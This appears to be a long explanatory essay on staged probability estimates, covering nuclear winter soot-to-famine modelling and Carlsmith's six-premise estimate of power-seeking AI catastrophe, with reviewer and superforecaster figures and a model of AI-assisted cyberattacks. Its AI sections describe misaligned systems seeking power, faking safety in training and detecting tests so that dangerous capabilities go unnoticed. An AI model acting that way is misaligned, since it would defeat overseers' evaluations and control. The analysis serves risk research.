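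In *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, a submission to a United Nations panel, Jehn (2026) cites research in which continued trade and rapid adaptation prevent many, and possibly all, of these deaths. Jehn wrote the submission with help from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which has a stake in the optimistic answer because it develops emergency foods such as seaweed and protein grown in bioreactors. But Jehn also cites work showing that even small nuclear exchanges severely disrupt trade, and says that almost nobody has studied how governments might keep trade going.

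Other factors that Xia's team left out would make the famine worse. The team did not model shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which by one estimate Jehn cites could cut production by up to 70 per cent. Part of that cut would add to the losses from the climate. Modellers have also not calibrated their crop models for the dim light of a nuclear winter. Growth-chamber trials have begun but will supply only a first data point. The study used one climate model, one crop model and one fishery model, with a single climate run for each soot load above 5 Tg. The table therefore gives a point estimate for each soot load, with no range.

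### When the "if" disappears

Xia and her colleagues wrote in their abstract that more than 5 billion people could die from a war between the United States and Russia. The subheading of Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* went further, beginning "Smoke from burning cities would engulf Earth after a nuclear war". The article calls the 5 billion a worst case, and the subheading attributes the claim to models, but a reader would still come away with a forecast of the effects of nuclear war. The study had started from 150 Tg of soot and calculated the effects of that.

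The description "a war between the United States and Russia" leaves out several conditions behind the 5 billion figure. The 150 Tg case assumes that 4,400 weapons strike urban targets in seven countries, including France, Germany, Japan and China. The National Academies committee's largest baseline scenario has 2,000 warheads, and the committee wants modellers to use a realistic mix of urban and other targets. At the same soot per weapon, 2,000 warheads would produce about 68 Tg if every one hit a city. The 5 billion figure also assumes that trade halts and that farmers don't change what they grow.

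The figure of 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan has the same problem. Five of the six rows in the table describe such a war, with 255 million to 2.5 billion people left without food. That tenfold range comes from different assumptions about the arsenals and the resulting soot. It does not include the disagreement with Los Alamos over how much soot a given attack would send up.

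Reporting a conditional result without its condition amounts to treating the condition as certain. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 paper on what might end humanity, repeats the figures of 2 and 5 billion without the soot loads they depend on, although it immediately adds that Reisner's team expects less soot and milder effects. Including the condition is easy, and other researchers have done it. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, a study of New Zealand, puts a "no winter" case beside its soot scenarios. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, which plans diets for a 150 Tg winter, describes that load as only one possible outcome and lists the uncertainties behind it.

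### Two studies of the same 150 teragrams

The 2026 skin cancer study, *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, has the same conditional design. Xia and Robock are among its authors. Soot heats the stratosphere and speeds up the destruction of ozone, which lets more ultraviolet light through, but soot also blocks some of that light. The team estimated deaths from the simulated changes in ultraviolet light, using the percentage rise in skin cancer for each 1 per cent rise in exposure.

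With 5 Tg of soot, ozone loss increases ultraviolet light at the surface more than the soot's shading reduces it. The team estimates 5,300 additional deaths worldwide over 15 years with one version of the atmospheric chemistry, and 9,800 over 10 years with a newer version. Over a century, the totals are about 21,000 and 75,000. With 150 Tg, shading has the larger effect at first. The most harmful ultraviolet light reaching the surface falls by about 90 per cent within six months, and rises to 40 per cent above normal only in the eighth and ninth years. This results in about 8,500 fewer skin cancer deaths in the first 15 years.

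So a modeller who does not know whether a war would produce 5 or 150 Tg cannot say whether skin cancer deaths would rise or fall. The disease killed roughly 72,000 people a year in the baseline population, so even the higher total of 75,000 extra deaths over a century is about 1 per cent of the deaths expected anyway, although the paper's key points refer to "massive amounts of extra skin cancer deaths".

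The study holds the world's population at its level in 2000 and leaves out deaths from the war and from famine. The paper states this openly, and it is a sensible way to isolate the effect of ultraviolet light. But the figure for 150 Tg then assumes that billions of people survive and avoid skin cancer, while Xia's table for the same amount of soot shows most of them without food by the end of the second year. Each result is valid under its own assumptions, but the two can't be added together. A model of the whole chain would have to subtract the famine deaths from the population before estimating skin cancer.

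### One distribution from warhead to cooling

Stan Pinsent has tried to model most of the chain using probability distributions instead of fixed inputs. His model, published online, covers wars with more than 100 detonations that involve the United States, Russia or both. It starts with the soot from a hundred 15-kiloton explosions, which he represented with a lognormal distribution, a curve that is bell-shaped on a log scale. He set the 95th percentile at 5 Tg, from Toon's group, and the 5th at 0.0044 Tg, a reduced version of the Los Alamos figure.

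He then adjusted for the larger weapons in the big arsenals, assuming that 13 to 30 of them produce as much soot as a hundred small ones. He took the number of detonations from published forecasts and assumed that on average 30 per cent of warheads would be aimed at cities, with a range from 0.7 to 80 per cent. He used a curve fitted to Xia's results to estimate the cooling from the soot.

Pinsent's 90 per cent range for the cooling is 0.004 to 4°C, a factor of a thousand. He estimates that about a fifth of such wars would cool the land by at least 1°C, and 1 per cent would cool it by at least 4°C. The 1 per cent figure doesn't quite fit the range, since a central 90 per cent range ending at 4°C leaves 5 per cent of cases above it. Assuming a 10 per cent chance of a large nuclear war per century, he puts the chance of a nuclear winter at about 2 per cent per century. After adding a stage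 for trade and adaptation, he gets an average of 75,000 deaths a year.

Pinsent got the low end of his soot range by cutting the Los Alamos figure from 0.2 to 0.0044 Tg, on the ground that only part of the emitted soot reaches the stratosphere. But the 0.2 Tg already counted only the soot above 12 kilometres. His figure is still close to the 0.004 Tg that results from giving the Los Alamos fires a realistic soot yield. However, it describes fires in an American suburb.

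A critic objected that the smooth curve between the two ends puts most of its probability on intermediate amounts of soot, which neither team predicts. The critic argued that the main question is whether firestorms form at all, because a lot of soot goes up if they do and hardly any if they don't. The critic wanted Pinsent to estimate the probability of firestorms first and weight the soot accordingly. Pinsent agreed that firestorms were the central question. He replied that he had considered a yes-or-no model but found no fair way to turn the evidence into odds, and he accepted that his approach was highly subjective.

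Pinsent's curve still implies odds on which team is right. Its average is about 0.7 Tg, the same as if Toon's 5 Tg had a probability of about 14 per cent and the other team's 0.0044 Tg had the rest. Someone who thought the teams equally likely to be right would expect 2.5 Tg, more than three times as much. Pinsent reports that raising the low end of his range to 0.5 Tg radically changes the forecast cooling.

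The yes-or-no version has weaknesses too. When Los Alamos simulated a firestorm, the share of soot that rose above 12 kilometres hardly changed, so the teams would still disagree even if they all expected firestorms. An intermediate soot total is also plausible, because a real war would hit many cities, and differences in their density and weather would average out over hundreds of fires. A mistake in the theory of fire would not average out, because it would affect the estimate for every city. Pinsent combines both kinds of uncertainty in a single curve, and so treats a disagreement between models (structural uncertainty) as if it were an unknown number inside one model. His estimate is still more useful than a bare conditional for anyone deciding how much to spend on preparation, because he states his weights and readers can change them.

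### Does uncertainty always grow along the chain?

The National Academies committee had the expertise to attempt a similar estimate but did not produce one. Congress had asked it for an independent review. The committee first examined classified modelling of the particles that explosions and fires would emit, then assessed the open research on the whole sequence. Its 2025 review contains no modelling of its own and does not connect its four war scenarios to outcomes. The committee concluded that no one can precisely predict the consequences of a particular war, because of the lack of data, understanding and tested models.

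The committee considers knowledge of the climate stage relatively robust, and the strongest in the chain. It finds substantially weaker understanding of how countries would use their weapons, how cities would burn, and how ecosystems and societies would respond. It sees a paradox in this, because policymakers most need answers about the human parts of the chain, where uncertainty is greatest. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that the committee largely avoided judging which studies were more credible.

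In its summary, the National Academies committee also says that overall uncertainty about the outcome "increases monotonically and accumulates over the entire assessment pathway", meaning that it rises at every step. In one sense this must be true, because someone forecasting famine has to know everything that someone forecasting soot has to know, and has to understand crops and trade as well.

The claim is not true in general if it is about the spread of results. A stage whose output levels off narrows the range of values passing through it, and the committee itself says the loss of sunlight may level off once the smoke is thick enough.

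Another example comes from Xia's table, where raising the soot from 5 to 16 Tg, a factor of 3.2, multiplies the number of people without food by 3.6. Raising it from 47 to 150 Tg, also a factor of 3.2, multiplies that number by only 2.1. Above 150 Tg, more soot could increase the number by at most about a quarter, because the study's world has only 6.7 billion people. A forecaster who was sure of at least 150 Tg but had no idea of the upper limit would therefore know the famine toll far more precisely than the amount of soot.

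The food stage also adds its own errors. Suppose the soot is uncertain by a factor of 3.2 in the upper part of the range, which alone makes the toll uncertain by a factor of 2.1. If the two sources of error are independent and combine in quadrature on a log scale, the toll is more uncertain than the soot when the food stage's own error exceeds a factor of about 2.4. It probably does, since the choice between closed borders and equal sharing can change the number of people without food at 47 Tg from 2.5 billion to zero. The committee is therefore probably right about famine, but only because researchers understand food and trade so poorly. In a chain with a well-understood final stage, the final result could be less uncertain than the input.

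### Comparing models on fixed inputs

The committee's remedy is to compare models stage by stage on fixed inputs, as climate scientists have done in more than 30 model intercomparison projects. The committee would extend this method to the whole nuclear chain, starting with war games to produce plausible scenarios. Fire scientists would then compare estimates of fuel, spread and emissions, and atmospheric modellers would compare plumes. Climate modellers would run simulations with the same amounts, heights and compositions of smoke, and crop and ecosystem modellers would use the resulting climates.

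Some small comparisons of models exist already. Crop modellers have run six models on the climate produced by 5 Tg of soot, and the model that Xia's team used gave smaller losses than the average of the six. The skin cancer study provides another rough comparison, because its two totals for a century differ by a factor of 3.5 although both assume 5 Tg of soot. According to Ross, a project at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria is modelling food insecurity after nuclear war as part of a wider crop-modelling initiative. But Jehn reports that no intercomparison project exists for nuclear winter itself, and that many published studies rely on the same underlying climate data.

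The committee says that fixed inputs can "prevent propagation of uncertainties across systems". That holds only within the experiment, because any prediction of what a war would do is still subject to uncertainty about how much soot it would produce.

To get an estimate for the war, someone has to give each soot input a probability. For example, two readers might consider a large war with only three possible outcomes from Xia's table. A reader who gives 150 Tg of soot a probability of 80 per cent, 47 Tg 15 per cent and 5 Tg 5 per cent would expect about 4.7 billion people without food. Another who swaps the probabilities of 150 Tg and 5 Tg would expect about 850 million. These probabilities are invented, but both readers accept every row of the table. Even a perfect comparison of climate and crop models would not resolve their disagreement, which is about the war and the fires.

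Recombining the stages also requires knowing which inputs occur together, since the largest soot loads may be the ones that rise highest. Fixed inputs also leave out feedbacks between stages. In Xia's calculation, for example, the deaths neither reduce the demand for food nor leave farms short of workers.

Some stages of the chain may be missing from the models. Jehn describes a 2026 study which found that frost would reach deeper into the ground after a nuclear war and probably disrupt drinking water across much of the Northern Hemisphere. Researchers had considered water supplies before, but not this way of losing them. Comparing models cannot reveal a missing stage if they all omit it.

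### Research in late 2026

The comparisons also need money and cooperation. In the abstract of Toon's lecture of October 2026, CISAC says that no US federal agency has developed a research programme, although the National Academies panel recommended that several agencies fund the work. The abstract lists measurements that could reduce uncertainty in the early stages of the chain. Satellites can now map the types and volumes of buildings, which would improve estimates of fuel. Sampling the smoke of burning buildings would show how much of it is soot, and research aircraft could study how wildfire smoke rises. Toon has defended the high estimates for four decades, but these measurements could just as easily count against them. If real buildings yielded little soot, his group's estimate of 5 Tg would fall.

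The rival teams cooperate poorly. Ross writes that scientists at the US nuclear weapons laboratories do not work with university researchers on this subject, and that the university researchers learn of the laboratories' work from conferences and publications. Jehn adds that outsiders cannot easily obtain the Los Alamos data and code, so they cannot reproduce the laboratory's results. Ross attributes the scientific split to institutional interest, since the laboratories benefit from a strong nuclear posture and many university researchers hope to weaken the case for a first strike. Livermore's recent work does not fit that explanation well, because its team found serious cooling from fires in dense cities. Institutional interest is still a reason not to treat the published estimates as a random sample of expert opinion.

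In December 2024, the United Nations General Assembly voted to set up a scientific panel of 21 experts on the effects of nuclear war, whose report is due in 2027. The panel will examine physical and social consequences from the first days to decades later, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). It will also cover radiation, which the National Academies review left out apart from basic weapon effects. The UN's previous study, from 1988, does not consider how the effects of even a limited war would spread through today's interconnected economy, according to a statement from UNODA (2026).

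Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) describes a consultation the panel held in New York in April 2026. The panel was still working when Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) appeared in November. The panel's mandate is to draw conclusions and identify gaps for future research. Unless someone measures the smoke from burning buildings before the panel reports, its members will have to choose between the existing soot estimates or publish a separate result for each.

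## How is the probability of an AI catastrophe split into stages?

The best-known staged estimate of AI catastrophe consists of six claims, each either true or false, whereas each stage of the nuclear winter chain passes on a quantity, such as a mass of soot. Joseph Carlsmith, then a research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the probability that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power against their designers' intentions would cause an existential catastrophe, which he defines as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Such an event could be extinction, or people could survive it but have no further say in what happens.

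### Which systems, and what kind of failure?

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Advanced systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. Planning systems use a model of the world to choose actions that serve their objectives. Strategically aware systems have a model good enough to represent what would happen if they gained or lost power over people. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, plans but isn't strategically aware, because it models only the game.

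Carlsmith calls unintended behaviour misaligned when it results from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is incompetent, not misaligned. Not all misaligned behaviour threatens humanity. A program that runs an electricity grid might cut off one town during storms because of a flaw in its objectives. That could do serious harm, but the program is not trying to gain control of anything else or to stop engineers from switching it off.

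Carlsmith worries more about power-seeking because power helps with almost any objective. A system pursuing the wrong goal would usually do better with more money or computing power, and worse if someone shut it down. He treats this as a claim about how such systems will tend to behave, and thinks it is one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead. He calls a system "practically PS-aligned" if it never seeks power in misaligned ways on the inputs it actually receives. Full PS-alignment requires the same on every physically possible input. A system with dangerous tendencies can therefore be practically PS-aligned if nothing ever triggers them.

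### Six premises and their product

Each credence in the table is conditional on all the premises above it. The running product is the probability that every premise so far is true.

| Premise | Claim about the world by 2070 | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
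| Alignment difficulty | Practically PS-aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Major failures | Deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
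| Catastrophe | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith based his feasibility estimate on his own forecast of AI progress and on research by colleagues. His 80 per cent for incentives reflects how useful planning and strategic awareness are in business, science and war. Most of the remaining 20 per cent covers the possibility that collections of specialised systems could do the same work without either.

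He found it much harder to judge how difficult alignment would be. Developers select systems that behave well in training but don't directly control or understand the systems' objectives, and a system might pretend to be safer than it is. But training against visible power-seeking might remove much of the problem, and ordinary testing should expose many faults before release.

For major failures, he expected competition to push people into using risky systems, but smaller accidents to serve as warnings. He put disempowerment at only 40 per cent because failures could cause $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, without coming close to ending human control. But he thought a world that had let failures become that severe would struggle to recover. He admitted that he had not thought much about the last premise.

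The six probabilities multiply to about 5 per cent (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051). Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for scenarios in which a premise is false but the catastrophe happens anyway, for example if researchers built APS systems out of curiosity. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which multiply to 4.6 per cent.

He asked readers not to rely heavily on these numbers. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. Using low values for every premise gave a total of about 1 per cent, and using high values gave about 40 per cent. Sampling each premise's probability from a range, as later simulations do, narrowed the spread somewhat.

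In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. The note gives only the new total, and the six credences in the report are still the ones from 2021. If he had become certain about the first two stages, feasibility and incentives, and left the other four credences unchanged, the product would have risen only to 9.9 per cent. He must therefore have become more pessimistic about at least one of the later stages, unless he had become almost certain about the first two and was also counting scenarios outside the six premises.

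### Reviewers and superforecasters

Twelve people, including philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers, reviewed the report and gave their own overall probabilities of catastrophe. The philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.00002 per cent, or one in five million. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI alignment, gave more than 77 per cent. The median of the twelve was just under 3 per cent.

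A second group consisted of superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 for the superforecasters' reviews of the report and for related forecasts. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of them classed as AI experts, answered the questions separately. They then discussed their answers on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them, and gave final forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

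The reviewer column below covers the nine who put a number on all six premises. The superforecaster columns give medians.

| | Carlsmith | Nine reviewers, lowest to highest | Superforecasters, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 25–90% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 20–90% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 0.1–80% | 50% | 58% |
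| Major failures | 65% | 10–90% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 0.5–95% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 50–98% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | – | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Stated total | 5% | 0.00002–65% | 0.3% | 1% |

Thorstad gave the lowest figures on incentives, alignment difficulty and disempowerment. Without him, the reviewers differ by at most a factor of nine on any premise, but their totals still range from 0.4 to 65 per cent, a factor of about 160, because moderate disagreements in the same direction multiply across premises.

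Disagreements about individual stages can also cancel out. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both put the overall probability of catastrophe at 2 per cent. Wallace gave only a 10 per cent chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but a 95 per cent chance of major failures if the earlier premises held. The engineer put feasibility at 90 per cent and major failures at 10 per cent, expecting warnings and feedback to prevent the worst failures.

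The superforecasters considered the early stages more likely than Carlsmith did. Their final medians, multiplied through the alignment difficulty stage, give 42 per cent, twice his figure. They thought it much less likely that misaligned systems would do enormous damage or take over, and that a takeover would count as an existential catastrophe. Over the whole chain, their product is about a twenty-fifth of his.

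Their direct estimate was 1 per cent, about five times the 0.2 per cent obtained by multiplying their medians for each stage. The organisers had asked about such gaps because of a claim that splitting an argument into stages biases people towards low totals. In September 2022, however, the product was 0.9 per cent, higher than the median total estimate of 0.3 per cent.

Part of the explanation is arithmetical, because the product of the stage medians can differ from the median of people's individual products. Suppose three people estimate the probabilities of two stages as 10 and 90 per cent, 90 and 10 per cent, and 50 and 50 per cent. Their products are 9, 9 and 25 per cent, so the median product is 9 per cent. But the median for each stage is 50 per cent, and multiplying those medians gives 25 per cent. Such disagreement about which stage is unlikely could account for the September gap.

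The gap in May more likely arose because some forecasters gave totals higher than the product of their own answers. At least two had done so in September. One gave a total of 15 per cent with answers that multiply to 0.4 per cent, and another gave 5 per cent with answers that multiply to 0.007 per cent. They may have been considering routes to catastrophe outside the six premises, or may not have checked the multiplication.

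Carlsmith became somewhat more sceptical of his own view, but he did not move far towards the superforecasters' estimates. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions that take decades to resolve. He also regarded the catastrophe premise as largely an ethical question, on which forecasting skill gives no special authority.

### Updating the early premises

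Capable AI agents are now in wide use, and companies compete to build better ones. One could therefore set feasibility and incentives to 1 and keep Carlsmith's other figures, which gives 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.099, or about 10 per cent.

A strict reader might not count today's agents as APS systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review published in February 2026, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control, though they were improving in relevant areas. Whether today's agents count makes little difference to the total, which is still 8.9 per cent if the first two premises are each given a probability of 95 per cent.

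Keeping the other figures fixed is a much bigger assumption. Carlsmith's 40 per cent for alignment difficulty is conditional on APS systems becoming feasible before 2070. It averages over early and late arrivals, and over many ways of building the systems. Someone who learns that the systems arrived in the 2020s and were built by training very large neural networks knows more than that condition states, and should use that information.

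To see how much this could matter, suppose Carlsmith had put the chance that feasible APS systems would arrive before 2030 at 20 per cent, and the chance that they would come later at 80 per cent. If he put alignment difficulty at 60 per cent for an early arrival and 35 per cent for a late one, the weighted average would be 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 35 = 40 per cent. News of an early arrival would then raise alignment difficulty to 60 per cent and the total probability of catastrophe to about 15 per cent. But 20 per cent for an early arrival and 45 per cent for a late one also average 40 per cent, and with those numbers the same news would leave the total unchanged at about 5 per cent. Both sets of numbers are invented, and both are compatible with his published credences.

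When Carlsmith gave his 40 per cent, he noted that 50 years was a long time in which to make progress on alignment. If advanced AI arrives early, most of that time is lost, and more years remain before 2070 in which something could go wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which could allow dangerous capabilities to go unnoticed before release. This weakens Carlsmith's expectation that testing will catch many problems.

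People already use AI agents widely, and misaligned power-seeking has not caused anything close to $1 trillion of damage. This is some evidence against a high probability of major failures, though it is weak if the dangerous systems will be much more capable than today's. Using weaker systems first may also produce warnings while people can still correct mistakes.

Wallace and the engineer had equal totals before the same update, but not after it. With feasibility and incentives set to 1, Wallace's remaining figures multiply to 21 per cent and the engineer's to 5 per cent. The superforecasters' product rises only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, because nearly all their doubt was about later stages.

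The difficulty arises because each stage passes only a "yes" to the next. A climate modeller given a figure of 5 Tg of soot can also ask about the soot's height and the season. Someone told only that APS systems are feasible doesn't know how capable they are, who has them, or how their developers trained them, and all of these affect the next probability.

### Trees, networks and expert panels

Carlsmith's chain follows one path through what could be a much larger diagram. Engineers have several ways of drawing the rest, and Touzet and colleagues' December 2025 review shows how each could apply to AI.

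Unlike the event tree in the reactor example, a fault tree starts with the disaster and works back to its causes, joining them with "and" or "or". In one example, the disaster is an AI disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. In a simplified tree, this might require that the fakes are convincing and that either human checkers miss them or recommendation algorithms spread them widely. If these three conditions are independent and have probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the chance of at least one of the last two is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44 per cent, and the chance of the disaster is half that, 22 per cent. Fault trees also help analysts find the smallest combinations of failures that would be enough to cause the disaster, which are often the best places to add safeguards.

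Both kinds of tree require someone to list the possible failures in advance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission could do this in its 1975 Reactor Safety Study for a plant with known components. Jackson, Raman and colleagues argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that the method fits general-purpose AI poorly, because such AI works in open-ended settings and its reasoning is opaque. Their paper draws on a workshop of 22 experts. They point out that the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act requires "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that there is no consensus on what would qualify.

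A Bayesian network is a diagram of events in which arrows run from each event to those it affects. Each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of outcomes of the events that point to it. For example, a table for alignment difficulty could give its probability with and without strong incentives to build the systems. Carlsmith's full version assumes strong incentives and puts the probability at 40 per cent. He lowers it to 35 per cent in his three-premise version because he no longer assumes them. Since he gives strong incentives a probability of 80 per cent, his figure without them must be about 15 per cent (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 15 = 35). A network would include both the 40 and the 15, whereas the chain of six premises uses only the 40 and leaves out every world without strong incentives.

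Networks also let analysts revise the whole diagram when new evidence arrives about one event. But they can require many probabilities. A yes-or-no event with three yes-or-no causes requires eight, and one with ten such causes requires 1,024. Jackson and colleagues list another obstacle, the difficulty of getting well-calibrated numbers from experts.

For AI, most of those numbers have to come from experts because there is so little historical data. Touzet and colleagues recommend structured elicitation, a fixed procedure for collecting experts' estimates. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, a facilitator shows them a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and they revise their answers. Organisers can also train the experts in estimating probabilities and recruit people with different backgrounds. The procedure can reduce the influence of dominant personalities, but it cannot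 provide evidence that none of the experts has.

### A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, combined several of these methods in nine models of cyberattacks, each covering a different scenario. Every model calculates the expected economic damage per year as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

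The probability that an attack succeeds is itself calculated from a chain of steps. The team took the possible steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' techniques under 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access to a network.

The team first used threat reports and past cases to estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. It then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty, taken from two test sets, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine cybersecurity experts answered this question for one scenario in a two-round Delphi study. To make estimates on a larger scale, the team had language models play the part of experts, and a human expert checked their answers for implausible values. A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the estimates.

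In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of 2025 raised the expected damage above the level without AI. In the models, expected damage was significantly higher still for an AI that could reliably solve every task in the two test sets. No single factor explained the increases. Because the four factors are multiplied together, a 20 per cent rise in each would roughly double the damage (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

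The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which have an upper limit. They also disagreed more when asked about more capable AI. The language models gave probabilities similar to the experts', but their estimates of quantities were often much lower. They also expressed less uncertainty, which may not reflect greater knowledge. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet, and published them partly so that critics could say which ones they dispute.

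### Which stages can anyone measure?

All four factors in the cyber model are measurable in principle. Investigators can count attacks and estimate losses, although victims hide some of them. The score on a hacking test is an interface variable, because evaluators measure it and the risk model takes it as an input, which is how Touzet and colleagues describe capability scores. The weak point is converting that score into an estimate of success against a real company, which still relies on expert judgement.

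An AI system that escapes human control is harder to model in this way. In the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray's team starts from how often similar events have happened without AI, and notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline.

Carlsmith's premises are harder to measure later in the chain. Tests can track the capabilities relevant to feasibility, and spending on AI agents is a reasonable measure of incentives. For alignment difficulty, researchers can count how often a system misbehaves in tests, but the count may be too low if the system detects that it is being tested. They also have no agreed unit for how much harder it is to build a safe system than an unsafe one.

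The premise about major failures sets a threshold in dollars, so people would probably know if it had come true. Smaller incidents can provide data beforehand, but estimating the chance of a trillion-dollar failure from their frequency still takes judgement. Disempowerment has no past cases, so its probability rests on judgement and loose analogies. The catastrophe premise would remain uncertain even if people had a complete description of the world after a takeover, because they would still have to decide how bad that world was.

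## Does uncertainty about each stage change the total probability?

Carlsmith reached his 5 per cent by multiplying six single numbers, although he was unsure of each one. Second-order uncertainty is uncertainty about the value of a probability, usually shown as a distribution over its possible values. In the 2022 essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a health economist writing as Froolow argued that people who ignore this uncertainty greatly overestimate the risk from AI. The essay was an entry in a contest held by the Future Fund, a philanthropic funder, which put the chance of catastrophe at 15 per cent if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI). Froolow's figure for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AGI was 1.6 per cent.

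### Forty-two people and 5,000 forecasts

Froolow surveyed readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, three websites where people often discuss AI risk. Of the 42 who answered, 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises, except that they assumed AGI would be invented, dropped the 2070 deadline, and added a stage to exclude disasters in which someone deliberately sets an AI against humanity.

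The lowest average answer was 57 per cent, for the chance that an AI's misaligned power-seeking would grow until it disempowered humanity. The highest was 97 per cent, for the chance that there would be strong incentives to build AGI. Multiplying the six averages gives 18.7 per cent. When Froolow asked directly for the overall risk, the average answer was 23.2 per cent.

Froolow then ran a simulation 5,000 times. Each run picked one person's answer at random, separately for each of the six questions, and multiplied the six answers. About 51 per cent of the runs gave a risk below 3 per cent, and around 5 per cent gave a risk of 50 per cent or higher. Froolow concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3 per cent.

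The headline figure of 1.6 per cent comes from averaging the 5,000 products by the geometric mean of their odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 20 per cent means odds of 0.25. To average n forecasts this way, one multiplies their odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back to a probability.

Froolow explains the low figure by arguing that a high probability at one stage cannot offset a low probability at another. Four stages at 60 per cent and one at 10 per cent multiply to 1.3 per cent, and adding a sixth stage at 100 per cent does not raise the product. This is correct and explains why so many of the products are small, but it does not imply that the overall probability is small.

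### Why the mean stays where it was

Suppose someone is unsure about the probabilities of two stages, X and Y. The mean of their product is

mean(X × Y) = mean(X) × mean(Y) + covariance(X, Y).

The covariance is positive if high values of X tend to come with high values of Y, negative if they tend to come with low values of Y, and zero if X and Y are independent. So if the stages are independent, the mean of the product equals the product of the means, however wide the uncertainty about each stage. This holds for any number of independent stages.

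The mean is also the probability that the catastrophe happens, because the calculation is the same for both. It weights the chance of catastrophe under each possible set of stage values by how likely that set is, then adds up the results. Second-order uncertainty about independent stages therefore leaves the total probability unchanged.

A chain of five stages shows how this is consistent with Froolow's many small products. The stages are independent, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 0.1 or 0.9.

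| Stages at 0.9 | Chance of this combination | Product | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 1 | 15.6% | 0.009% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 31.3% | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 0.7% | 7.3% |
| 4 | 15.6% | 6.6% | 32.8% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 59% | 59.0% |

Half of all draws give a product below 0.1 per cent. The mean is still 3.1 per cent, the same as if all five stages had a probability of 0.5, because a few high draws offset the many low ones. Draws with high probabilities for at least four stages are less than a fifth of the total but account for 92 per cent of the mean.

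If the probabilities of the five stages rise and fall together, only the top and bottom rows of the table can occur, each with a chance of one half. The mean total probability is then 29.5 per cent, more than nine times the mean for independent stages, even though the uncertainty at each stage is the same. Wider uncertainty at each stage does not change the mean by itself, but dependence between the stages can change it greatly.

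An interactive version of Carlsmith's argument, built in the modelling software Analytica, produces the same pattern with his figures. For each premise, its developers fitted a bell-shaped distribution on the log-odds scale to the spread of the reviewers' answers, and users can widen or narrow that distribution. With no spread, the model gives Carlsmith's 5 per cent. As the spread widens, the median falls to about 0.75 per cent, while the mean hardly moves.

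Adding uncertainty about each stage slightly lowers the mean total probability in the Analytica model, because the developers held each stage's median constant instead of its mean. Widening the distribution around a high median such as 95 per cent lowers its mean, since there is much more room below 95 than above it. When they held the means constant, the overall mean did not change. Their model treats the stages as independent, an assumption they thought was probably wrong.

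### Why the argument works for aliens

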